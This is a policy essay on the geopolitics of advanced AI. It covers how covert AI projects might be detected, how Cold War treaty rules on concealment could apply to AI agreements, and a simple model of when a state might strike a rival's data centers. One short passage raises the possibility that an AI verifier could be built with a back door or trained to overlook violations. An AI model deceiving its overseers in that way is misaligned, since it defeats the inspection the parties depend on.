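For AI, published estimates mostly concern how large a hidden project could be and not how long it could last. *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it considers the upper end difficult to conceal. The nuclear cases allow a crude estimate of time. If secret sites come to light at a constant rate, after four years on average, the chance that one stays hidden for *t* years is

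P(still hidden) = *e*^(−*t*/4)

A project that had to hide two years of construction and a 100-day training run would have a 57% chance of finishing undetected. If it used an openly built data center, it would have to hide only the run, and its chance would be 93%. The real figures could be very different, because an AI project uses far more electricity than most of these plants but needs no uranium.

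North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex is the closest parallel to an AI project in a commercial data center. Foreign satellites had photographed the complex for decades, yet North Korea installed about 2,000 centrifuges in an existing building there, and no outside analyst had publicly identified the hall before American visitors saw it.

### Iran's video of Stargate UAE

Iran's video threat against Stargate UAE, released on April 3, 2026, also showed where the site was. The Next Web (2026) describes a blurred satellite view of the desert that gives way to sharp night-vision footage of the site, with a caption about what Google had hidden. The Straits Times reports that the video included a map of the location, which was not publicly known, and that two people familiar with the matter confirmed it was correct.

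Epoch AI (2025) had told readers of its newsletter in November, more than four months earlier, that it had located and analyzed the site. A small research group with commercial images could therefore do what Iran's armed forces presented as a feat of intelligence. A state can't expect to keep the location of a gigawatt construction project secret, and blurring the site on a public map does little to protect it. Knowing the location was enough for Iran to choose a target, even though it didn't reveal which models would run there.

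### Can a rival observe progress?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also requires a state to know when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that, for four reasons, neither the United States nor China could reliably observe this.

Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress could also come in a burst that ends before anyone has understood the evidence. Research takes place in many labs, some with several sites, which stretches the agencies that watch them. Finally, the spying itself could provoke a conflict, because access that lets a state monitor a rival's model also lets it steal the model, and the rival can't tell which it intends.

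Arnold fears that the United States might see China accumulating chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Arnold also fears that the United States might miss a new model design and respond too late. A state could make such mistakes more likely by spreading false information about its progress.

Parts of this argument have good replies. The DeepSeek case was partly a failure of attention, since the company had published R1's base model, with a figure for its training cost, the month before. Hendrycks thinks that an intelligence recursion would take months, not days. Chips also still matter when algorithms improve, since a hidden project with 6% of the computing power of the largest run would need algorithms about 17 times as efficient to match it. Rodriguez and Cox argue similarly in their summary of Plan A, a proposed agreement between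 the United States and China. They report that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects.

These replies are persuasive about a small project in a secret location, but they don't address Arnold's concern about a leading developer that makes a breakthrough inside data centers everyone already knows about. Rivals could count the cooling towers correctly and still not know how capable the developer's unreleased model was.

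### What inspections would add

At a declared site, inspectors could see much of what satellites miss. They could count the chips and check serial numbers against sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a scheme in which they would also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the operator's declared work. If they still weren't sure what some chips were doing, the operator would switch those chips off and the inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

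Undeclared sites would remain the weak point, because inspectors could visit a building at short notice only if somebody already suspected it. Tracking every new chip from the factory would help, since inspectors would then only have to find chips hidden before the agreement. Such tracking is practical because there are few suppliers.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, inspections raised the chance of detecting a real project from 60% to 90% and cut false alarms from 10% to 2%. The probability that the project existed would then be 83% after an alarm and about 1% without one. Either result would be far more useful to a government in a crisis.

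Rodriguez and Cox estimate that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data center. The larger obstacle is consent, since inspectors might learn commercial and military secrets. Hosts can also deceive inspectors, as the Soviet Union did at its biological laboratories in 1991. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends developing verification technology with industry, but it also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing without a rival's cooperation.

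### Will AI help the seeker or the hider?

AI already helps people find data centers. Epoch AI uses it to search permit databases, and image-sorting programs can scan more land than any team of analysts. AI can also compare millions of customs records or detect unusual electricity use. These methods work best on large projects that leave extensive paperwork.

Some technologies make hidden programs harder to detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) simulates a contest between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons secretly and technologies that help others catch them. In some scenarios, the first kind grows almost exponentially while detection improves in steps, and uncertainty about hidden programs widens. The paper concludes that detection may no longer be enough unless governments also control the technologies that make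 hiding easier. Because this result follows largely from the assumed growth rates, it is a warning rather than a forecast.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and flood analysts with noise and disinformation. It argues that human spies will therefore matter more. Their work may also become harder, because counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where spies will meet their sources.

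AI could also help keep a project secret by doing most of its research, which would leave fewer engineers who might talk. If each informed person has a 0.1% chance of exposing the project in a year, cutting their number from 500 to 50 raises the chance that the project stays secret through two years of construction and a 100-day run from 32% to 89%.

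## Treaty rules against deliberate concealment

States could check on one another's AI projects more easily if they promised not to hide them. The United States and the Soviet Union made such a promise about missiles in 1972, and versions of it lasted until February 2026.

### The promise of 1972

On May 26, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the SALT I talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for these missiles. Neither agreement gave either side the right to send inspectors. Both relied on national technical means, a state's own tools for checking on others without entering their territory, chiefly satellites and signals intelligence.

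Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) has three parts:

1. Each side will use its national technical means to check compliance, in a way that respects international law.
2. Neither side will interfere with the other's national technical means.
3. Neither side will use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". This does not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

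The Interim Agreement repeats all three almost word for word.

The promise covered only what a state needed to see in order to check the limits in the agreement, so either side could go on hiding its tanks. It also allowed existing practices to continue, so the United States could keep overhauling submarines under cover, as it had for years.

The ABM Treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which delegates from both countries met privately at least twice a year to discuss anything that looked suspicious.

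### Shelters, nets and a rubber submarine

One of the first disputes was about shelters over American missile silos. Crews had long used small ones to keep out the weather while they worked. In 1973 they began using larger ones, of about 250 square meters, while strengthening the silos of Minuteman missiles. Between four and twelve of these stood at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviet Union objected that its satellites couldn't see underneath. The United States insisted that the shelters were only for the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

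Soviet concealment was more varied. In *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a paper by Secretary of State Kissinger (1975) for President Ford lists nets over launch pads at test sites, sheds over railway tracks at a missile factory, and covers over submarine sections at a shipyard. At the meeting, the director of the CIA showed Ford a photograph of a rubber dummy submarine with a bend in it.

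Kissinger nevertheless told Ford there was no evidence of a violation. Soviet delegates argued that the Interim Agreement didn't cover test ranges, and a CIA official pointed out that similar nets had been in place before 1972, so the nets might count as a current practice. Kissinger thought that no text could cover every case in advance, and that very detailed rules would only encourage each side to work around them. He preferred to let the commission resolve ambiguities.

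The commission could be slow. In 1973 the United States noticed new Soviet silos that would have violated the Interim Agreement if they held missiles. The Soviet Union replied that the silos were for controlling launches. American analysts came to agree, but the United States did not close the matter until early 1977. At recent growth rates, the largest AI training runs would grow more than a hundredfold during a dispute of that length.

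### Encrypted missile tests

A missile on a test flight radios measurements, called telemetry, to its operators. Rivals listen in to learn how much it can carry and how many warheads it releases. As Soviet engineers encrypted more of these signals, the United States found it harder to check that the Soviet Union was keeping to limits on new missiles.

The two countries tried to settle both arguments in SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, which they signed in June 1979. The treaty defines deliberate concealment as measures meant to hinder verification, and it bans silo shelters that impede verification. As a compromise on telemetry, each side may encrypt its signals unless doing so impedes verification of the treaty.

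That wording left the two sides to argue over which signals a rival needed. To complain about a particular signal, the United States would have had to reveal what it could intercept and how it used the information. The Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all its concealment under SALT II, though it valued the commission as a place to resolve disputes.

The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments said they would observe it. In a February 1985 message to Congress (White House, 1985), President Reagan reported that Soviet encryption had violated SALT II and that a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, violated the ABM Treaty. The radar violation was much easier to argue, because satellites could photograph the radar and the treaty specified where such radars could be built. The Soviet government admitted the radar violation in 1989.

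### What START added

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, banned concealment that impedes verification, whatever the reason for it. The text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty* drops the word "deliberate" and makes exceptions for weather shelters and for normal cover at missile bases.

START also told each side what it had to reveal:

- **Telemetry.** Each side had to broadcast all its measurements without encryption or jamming and hand over recordings afterwards. It could withhold them on up to eleven test flights a year.
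- **Data.** The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, and reported changes. Each mobile missile had a unique identifier.
- **Display.** Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to show mobile missiles to its satellites, which meant opening the roofs of their garages.
- **Inspections.** Inspectors could visit declared sites, new sites, closed sites, and certain factories to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles there.

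According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, American officials considered a treaty effectively verifiable if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, even if they couldn't catch every violation.

New START, which took effect in 2011, kept much of this system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the treaty included short-notice inspections, data exchanges, exhibitions of new weapons, and the old duty not to interfere with national technical means. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that the two sides made 18 inspection visits a year before the pandemic.

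### What remains in late 2026

Almost none of these rules are still in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, and START expired in 2009. Russia ended New START inspections in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally. President Trump called for a new and "modernized" treaty, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations in February. Neither government is known to have agreed to a replacement since.

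*After New START* (2026) explains that the United States now has to rely mainly on satellites and other national technical means to assess Russian forces. No arms treaty between the two countries now bars Russia from concealing those forces. China was never a party to the US-Russian treaties, so a US-Chinese rule on AI would have no earlier agreement between the two countries to build on.

### The 1972 wording applied to AI

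If the United States and China copied Article XII into an agreement on AI, it would achieve nothing by itself, because it bans only concealment that interferes with verifying another provision. Disguising a data center's cooling towers would violate the article if the agreement limited the size of data centers. But if the agreement limited the computing used in a training run, putting a roof over the chips would not violate the article, because a satellite couldn't see what they were computing even without the roof.

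The ban on interfering with national technical means would protect satellites from jamming and lasers. It is less clear whether it would protect hacking, since the 1972 agreements don't define the term. Much of what a rival wants to know about an AI project is on the developer's servers, and an engineer who fixes a security flaw may cut off a foreign intelligence service without knowing it. Governments are unlikely to accept that such a fix violates a treaty.

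The exemption for current practices would probably do the most damage.

| Practice | What it hides | Likely status under the 1972 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A roof over the chips | Their number and type | Allowed as ordinary construction |
| Encryption | What the chips compute | Allowed as ordinary commercial practice |
| Buying land through a shell company | The owner | Probably allowed, since developers already do it |
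| Cooling with sea or river water | Much of the heat | Allowed if the operator chose it to save money |
| Anti-drone nets | Details of the equipment | Disputed |
| A false wall with extra chips behind it | Undeclared chips | Arguably allowed, because satellites can't see indoors anyway |

Anti-drone nets could easily restart the 1970s arguments over deliberate concealment. Russian data center operators have good reason to hang them after Ukraine's drone strikes, but the nets would still partly block the view of a rival trying to count cooling units.

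The exemption would also reward haste. A state that expected to sign could start building underground beforehand and describe this as its current practice.

### What a workable rule would need

A better rule would follow START and state what each side must declare. Each government would list its large data centers and its advanced chips, with serial numbers. Any cluster above a set size that was missing from the list would be a violation. Inspectors who found one wouldn't have to prove what it was for or that anyone had meant to hide it.

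Checking the chips at a declared site would be fairly easy. If a tenth of them were missing, inspectors who looked for 44 serial numbers at random would have a 99% chance of noticing:

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99

Inspectors would need to make more visits than the 18 a year allowed under New START. If a country declared 300 data centers and was cheating at five of them, 18 random inspections would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one of the five. Ninety would raise that to 83%. Inspectors would also need the right to visit suspicious undeclared buildings at short notice.

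Earlier treaties also restricted where and how states could keep their weapons. Several of the practices they restricted are roughly equivalent to ways of protecting an AI project.

| Way of protecting a project | Earlier rule | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Burial | START banned underground facilities that missile submarines could enter | No large data center below a set depth |
| Relocation | The ABM Treaty banned deployment outside national territory | No unregistered clusters abroad |
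| Ships, trucks and satellites | The ABM Treaty banned sea-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems | Large clusters only at fixed sites on land |
| Stockpiles | START allowed at most 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers | A cap on chips in storage |
| Commingling | START kept bombers with different kinds of weapons at separate bases | Strategic AI work in separate buildings |

These comparisons have limits. AI companies use the same chips for customers and for research, while bombers had no civilian customers. Private companies also own most AI chips and would have to open their buildings under national law, a problem that did not arise with long-range missiles because only the two governments owned them.

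An agreement on AI should treat encryption more as START did than as SALT II did. A rule like SALT II's, against encryption that "impedes verification", would reopen the old argument about which data a rival needs. The agreement could instead list a few measurements that operators must hand over, such as power use, chip counts and the volume of traffic between racks, and let them encrypt everything else.

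Inspectors might still see valuable secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this through managed access, which lets a host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. This works in a chemical plant because the evidence is in tanks and pipes, but logging off the computers in a data center would remove much of what the inspectors came to check.

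Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do this part of the inspection, though they call the idea speculative. An AI verifier would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the operator had complied, so no foreign official would see the code. Both governments would have to trust the verifier, and each would suspect the other of building in a back door or training it to overlook violations.

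### Proposals on the table

Hendrycks and colleagues want "formal understandings" that states will not fortify large data centers. They fear that even rumors of fortification could frighten a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja ask more loosely that states avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation.

A ban on concealment wouldn't prevent fortification, because a state could build a bunker, declare it, and invite inspectors in. The proposal also doesn't define fortification, so the term could cover ordinary commercial data centers. Nearly all of them have backup generators, which make them harder to shut down, and many have thick outer walls. A limit on depth, or on air defenses within a certain distance, would be easier to check than a general ban on fortification.

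Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't threaten to punish a violation it can't detect without the inspections. It could threaten something else, such as a rival's ordinary industry, but states have reason to resist such blackmail, and information obtained this way would need very careful checking. MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, where monitoring is more practical.

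MIRI researchers followed this approach in a draft agreement they published in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about twice what volunteers used to train Covenant-72B. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s use about 22 kilowatts, roughly 1/450 of the power used by the smallest data center that satellites reliably detect, so enforcement would depend mainly on tracking chips.

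The threshold is low because training could be dispersed across many small clusters. Sixteen H100s would need almost six years to reach the training limit, but a hundred clusters of that size, linked by low-communication training, could reach it in about three weeks.

A strict cap also makes cheating more valuable. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would fall far behind in an open race, but if everyone else limited training runs to 10²⁴ operations, it could exceed that limit in about eight hours. The MIRI draft therefore needs better verification than Plan A, the proposed American-Chinese agreement, which assumes that declared projects will stay well ahead of any hidden one.

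### Would a threatened state agree to stay exposed?

A government that expects an attack on its data centers has reason to refuse these rules, because the lists and inspections would help the attacker choose targets and a ban on bunkers would keep those targets easy to destroy.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would probably prefer mutual visibility and leverage to an all-out race that each treats as a national emergency. This argument is more persuasive for two states of similar strength than for a weak state facing a strong one. They add that the threat of sabotage could push reluctant states into an agreement, but it does little to reassure the threatened state, which might respond by building underground facilities faster.

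The Cold War treaties offer a better answer, because they required less exposure than the objection implies. Each side had to let the other count its missiles, but did not have to reveal where all of them were at any given moment. Submarines stayed hidden at sea. Under START, mobile missiles could leave their bases and disperse, and the treaty explicitly allowed concealment in the areas where they operated. The two sides also agreed not to publish the coordinates and site diagrams they exchanged, so neither had to reveal them to its other enemies.

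An AI agreement could make the same distinction by requiring a state to declare its chips and admit inspectors while letting it keep its bunkers, air defenses and backup copies. Declaring the largest sites would give away little, since rivals can already find them, but declaring small clusters would be a bigger sacrifice. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to be vulnerable as well as visible, and an agreement on these terms would only make them visible.

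A ban on protection is much harder to accept, partly because of third parties. The UAE has to defend its data centers from Iran whatever Washington and Beijing decide, and Russia has to defend its own from Ukraine. The ABM Treaty had the same problem. When President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal in December 2001, he argued that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states, which were not parties to it.

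The right to withdraw makes signing a treaty less risky. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. A similar clause would work well for a ban on underground data centers, since a large one would take years to build, but badly for a cap on training, because a 100-day run could start the day the notice expired and finish before rivals had agreed on a response.

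## Whether protection makes conflict less or more likely

A ban on fortifying AI projects makes sense only if fortification makes conflict more likely, and nuclear history seems to suggest the opposite. During the Cold War, both superpowers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos so that neither could disarm the other by attacking first. Strategists usually consider this stabilizing, because a state that can still retaliate after a surprise attack has less reason to launch early in a crisis. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to attack. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because protecting a submarine preserves a state's ability to retaliate, while protecting an AI project lets the state keep developing more powerful AI.

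### Retaliation and dominance

Protecting a missile submarine preserves its owner's ability to retaliate, which mainly threatens a state that attacks first. If the fears behind MAIM are right, protecting a superintelligence project preserves a bid for dominance. The project would threaten rivals as soon as it succeeded, because its owner might then be able to neutralize their nuclear deterrents.

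Missile defense shows how protection can threaten a rival. Suppose two states have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield is almost useless if the other state fires everything. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 900 of the other's warheads on the ground, the shield might stop the remaining 100. A system that only shoots down incoming missiles can therefore make a first strike more attractive. Fear of this effect led to the ABM Treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues think fortified AI projects would alarm rivals in a similar way.

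The ABM Treaty restricted only one kind of protection, missile defense. It originally let each side defend its capital and one field of long-range missiles, and a 1974 protocol cut this to a single site. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States briefly defended missiles in North Dakota, which protected its ability to retaliate. Both countries could still harden their silos and hide their submarines, and neither had to leave its weapons laboratories open to bombing. MAIM comes close to requiring this, because an AI training site, like a weapons laboratory, is where a state would create the capability its rivals fear.

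A more selective rule for AI might limit how much computing a state can shelter. A state that runs its cyber defenses on AI needs some of its chips to survive an attack, just as it needs some of its missiles to. A tenth of its chips might be enough for defense, but a training run that took the whole fleet 100 days would take that tenth 1,000 days. A rival would have less to fear from a shelter of that size than from one that could hold the whole fleet.

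AI projects also differ from nuclear missiles in silos because destroying them doesn't weaken the victim's ability to strike back. A country that loses its data centers still has its missiles and can bomb the attacker's project in return. Exposure therefore doesn't automatically give an advantage to whoever strikes first, but it does favor the state that is behind, which loses less if both projects are destroyed. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen.

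James Fearon, in another chapter of the same volume, doubts that advanced AI would end nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right without a realistic rehearsal, and the defender could add decoys or hide more weapons. He thinks a perfect missile defense would be even harder. If Fearon is correct, a protected AI project threatens a nuclear-armed rival much less than MAIM's proponents think. But leaders will act on what they believe, as Mueller points out, and a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent might still attack.

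### Why exposure might keep the peace

Hendrycks and Khoja argue against hardening because it takes resources away from research and reveals hostile intent. The second argument applies most clearly to a state that keeps hardening its project after refusing inspections and ignoring milder attacks, and they think this behavior would justify a tougher response. They also warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

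The first argument depends on which protection the racing state chooses. Building data centers underground could add years to a project, but a company with private fiber can spread a training run over many sites at modest cost, and keeping a copy of the weights at a remote site costs almost nothing. A state in a hurry would start with measures like these.

The second argument depends on how often harmless projects harden too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a project is dangerous. If 90% of dangerous projects harden and only 30% of harmless ones do, then seeing a project harden raises the estimate to

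(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 43%

If 80% of harmless projects harden as well, the estimated probability of hostile intent rises only to 22%. The drone strikes of 2026 have moved the world closer to this case, since data center operators in Russia and the Gulf now have an obvious reason to want nets, concrete and interceptors. Refusing to admit inspectors is better evidence of hostile intent than building a bunker. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is more convincing when a state does both.

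### Why protection might keep the peace

Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that peace came from each side's inability to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent. In an earlier essay, Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Mueller predicted that the United States and China would watch each other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity. Nobody could say exactly when a project had become dangerous enough to attack, so each side would be ready to attack at the slightest alarm. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also use it to block the attack, which gives states in the race a reason to hurry.

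Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, would make a preemptive strike on the American AI industry unworkable by hiding, dispersing, hardening and duplicating its parts. The United States would also promise not to attack China's AI projects, and it would keep up with Chinese progress so that it never became desperate. There is a tension in this plan, because the United States would conceal parts of its own AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each side's concealment would make the other more fearful.

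The plan also relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. If the leader gains a little in biology this year and a little in cyberwarfare the next, its rivals have time to adapt and no single project is worth a war. But if AIs that design better AIs could produce a decisive lead within months, a project that could survive attack would give its owner a good chance of gaining that lead.

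Wildeford and Delaney describe a tougher version, in which the United States hardens its projects, makes their progress hard to judge and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements. It appeals to them partly because it would keep a decisive American victory possible. Mazarr, by contrast, wants protection so that nobody can impose dominance. China could not tell from an American bunker which of these aims it served.

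Mueller is more optimistic about this problem, because most ways of protecting an AI project, such as installing backup generators, add little offensive power. This reassures a rival that fears the owner's present weapons, but not one that fears what the project will produce. Mueller accepts that a state can't fully protect its projects and also reassure rivals by leaving those projects vulnerable. He adds that most of the cost of protection comes at the start, and that private American companies may resist paying it.

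Protection on both sides could be more stable. If neither the United States nor China could destroy the other's projects, neither would need to fear losing its own in a crisis, and the state that was behind could no longer close the gap with a missile attack. Frelinger and Mueller likewise present resilience as a way to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than as a way to win it.

Protection would also matter to the state that is behind. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, though they consider both unlikely. Most discussion is about the second case, in which the lagging state attacks the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right about which is more likely, the leader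 may be less tempted to strike if the lagging state's project can survive an attack.

### A model of when to strike

The disagreement is partly about timing. Suppose a state is watching a rival's project and has to decide whether to strike now or wait. Let

- *q* be the probability that the project is dangerous,
- *L* be the state's loss if a dangerous project survives,
- *C* be the cost of striking, including retaliation, whether or not the strike works,
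- *p*₀ be the probability that a strike succeeds now, and
- *p*₁ be the probability that it succeeds later, when the state will know whether the project is dangerous.

If a later strike would still be worth its cost (*p*₁*L* > *C*), the expected losses are:

strike now: *C* + *q*(1 − *p*₀)*L*

wait: *q*[*C* + (1 − *p*₁)*L*]

Striking now is better if waiting has the larger expected loss, which simplifies to

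*q*(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > (1 − *q*)*C*

The left side is what the rival state loses by giving a dangerous project time to become harder to attack, and the right side is what it loses by attacking a project that turns out to be harmless.

With the invented values *q* = 0.2, *L* = 100 and *C* = 10, suppose a strike would succeed 80% of the time both now and later. Striking now has an expected loss of 14 and waiting has one of 6, so the state waits. If hardening will cut the later chance of success to 20%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 18, and the state strikes now. Once the hardening is finished, an immediate strike also has only a 20% chance of success. Its expected loss is 26, compared with 18 for waiting, so the state waits again.

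| Protection | Success now | Success later | Best choice | Chance of a strike | Chance that a dangerous project survives | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and none coming | 80% | 80% | Wait | 20% | 4% | 6 |
| Under construction | 80% | 20% | Strike now | 100% | 4% | 14 |
| Finished | 20% | 20% | Wait | 20% | 16% | 18 |
| Nearly perfect | 5% | 5% | Never strike | 0% | 20% | 20 |

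In this example, a strike is most likely while protection is being built. Nearly perfect protection prevents every strike but leaves the watching state worse off than before, because every dangerous project survives.

Some hardening is too weak to provoke an early strike. With these numbers, the chance that a later strike succeeds has to fall below 40% before the rival does better by striking now. Building the protection in small steps doesn't make an early strike less likely if the rival can see the whole plan, because the rival will compare its chances today with its chances when it learns whether the project is dangerous.

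Slow protective measures therefore create more danger than fast ones. An underground data center that takes years to build gives a rival years to consider attacking the construction site, whereas an owner can copy a model's weights to a vault within minutes, before a rival can react. But a rival can foresee that it will have much less chance of destroying the model once training ends, so it may be tempted to strike during the last weeks of a training run, even if the project is unfortified.

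### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes that waiting will reveal whether a project is dangerous, which it may not. If the state never finds out, it has to choose between striking without knowing and doing nothing. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 20, compared with 14 for striking an exposed project and 26 for striking a fully hardened one. The state therefore strikes an exposed project even though no hardening is coming, while finished hardening deters it.

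With partial information, the result lies between these extremes. Suppose the state will get an alarm for 60% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones, and will strike later only if the alarm sounds. Without hardening, waiting has an expected loss of 12.4, only slightly better than 14 for striking now. Hardening would then trigger an early attack if it cut a later strike's chance of success below about 67%, instead of 40%. AI Frontiers questions whether rivals can observe each other's progress. If they observe it poorly, MAIM is weaker, but building a bunker is also more dangerous.

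Protection may also change *q*, the probability that the project is dangerous. If hardening raises the rival's estimate from 20% to 43%, as in the earlier example, the threshold again moves to about 67%. A state might also be more willing to start a dangerous project once it has a safe place for it, and MAIM's supporters want projects exposed mainly for this reason. If finished protection doubles *q* to 40%, the rival still waits, but the chance of an eventual strike rises from 20% to 40%, and the chance that a dangerous project survives from 16% to 32%.

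A credible threat of retaliation makes an attack less likely. While the hardening is under construction, striking stops being worthwhile if the attacker's expected losses from it rise from 10 to more than 15. A state could therefore threaten retaliation during this period, as Wildeford and Delaney suggest, or bring inspectors in early so that the rival learns the truth while it can still act. Threats work best against attacks whose source would be obvious, such as a missile strike on American data centers. Mueller notes that a state that expects its sabotage to stay secret has little reason to fear retaliation.

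If two rival states harden their AI projects at the same time, the one that finishes first gets a period when its project is safe from retaliation and its rival's is still exposed. The rival can foresee this and may attack before that period begins. An agreement to protect projects at the same pace could shorten the period, though verifying it would require a good deal of trust.

### Israel's "zone of immunity"

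Israel's government made a similar argument about Iran's nuclear program in 2011 and 2012. Ehud Barak, the defense minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which it could continue toward a bomb without fear of an effective Israeli attack. He worried mainly about Fordow, the enrichment plant inside a mountain, where Iran began enriching uranium to a higher level in January 2012. On this view, Israel had to strike before the plant was fully operating, even if Iran had not yet decided to build a weapon.

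In the model's terms, Barak expected *p*₁ to fall sharply before Israel could learn Iran's intentions. American officials thought this test was too narrow, partly because the United States had larger bombs that could threaten Fordow for longer. The mountain protected Fordow less against American bombs than against Israeli ones, so Washington could wait even as Israel's chance to strike was running out.

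Israel did not attack that year. Barak later said that he and Prime Minister Netanyahu had wanted to strike on several occasions, but that military leaders and other ministers had held them back. Some of the public alarm may also have been meant to win tougher sanctions. Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow under the 2015 nuclear agreement and resumed only in November 2019, after the United States had left the agreement.

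Israel attacked in June 2025, thirteen years after the warning. It had destroyed much of Iran's advanced air defense the previous October, which gave it an unusually good chance to attack before Iran rebuilt, as Iran could be expected to do. The timing fits the model. But Israel still needed American bombers to attack Fordow effectively, as Barak had feared it might.

The long delay in Iran's case is evidence that a closing window to attack does not make war inevitable. Diplomacy had time to work, at least for a few years, and Israel had a stronger ally that could act later. China could not count on a stronger ally to destroy a buried American AI project, so its own window to attack might actually close. An AI project could also finish much sooner than Iran's nuclear program, which would leave less time for a deal.

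Israel faced a different deadline in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before Iraq loaded it with fuel. Prime Minister Begin argued that bombing a working reactor would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Here the chance of success was not about to fall, but the harm from a later strike was about to rise. If only the cost changes, striking now is better when

*q* × (later cost) > (present cost)

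so with *q* = 0.2 the later cost has to be more than five times as high. A state that plans to move hospital services into an AI data center could create a deadline of this kind. The hospitals might deter an attack once they arrived, but announcing the move in advance would give a rival a reason to act before then.

The strike on Osirak also led Iraq to protect its nuclear program better, through an enrichment effort that stayed hidden until 1991. A successful strike can therefore leave the attacker with a harder target the next time.

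### What the data center strikes of 2026 add

Iran's attacks on Amazon and Ukraine's attacks on Yandex are poor tests of whether protection prevents or provokes a war, because the wars were already under way. Iran and Ukraine did not have to consider what they would lose by breaking a peace, so *C* in the model is small. If *C* is 2 instead of 10, and the chance of success is 80% now, a fall of just over 8 percentage points is enough to make an early strike worthwhile. A country already at war therefore has good reason to fear that its enemy will attack its defenses before they are finished.

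There is no public evidence that plans to protect a site have prompted an attack on it. In the known cases, including the Emirati plans for mountain sites and Russia's guidance on bunkers, protection followed attacks. Ukraine hit Sberbank's unfinished data center, but nothing suggests that it did so because fortification was planned.

States such as the UAE can't leave their projects exposed to a hostile neighbor. A defense sized for drones may be a reasonable compromise for them, since it would do little to stop a major power's missiles. In the model, it might lower a major power's chance of success from 80% to 75%, which is too small a change to provoke an early strike in peacetime.

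### When strikes no longer work

Protection against missiles may change the form of an attack instead of preventing it. Mueller observes that an attacker can choose among the weak points that remain, so a defense that leaves some of them open may be worth little. Suppose a missile strike on a project known to be dangerous costs 10 and works 80% of the time, while a cyberattack costs 1 and works 30% of the time. With the same loss of 100 from a dangerous project, the net benefits are:

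- missile strike on an exposed site: 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70
- missile strike on a hardened site: 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10
- cyberattack on either: 0.3 × 100 − 1 = 29

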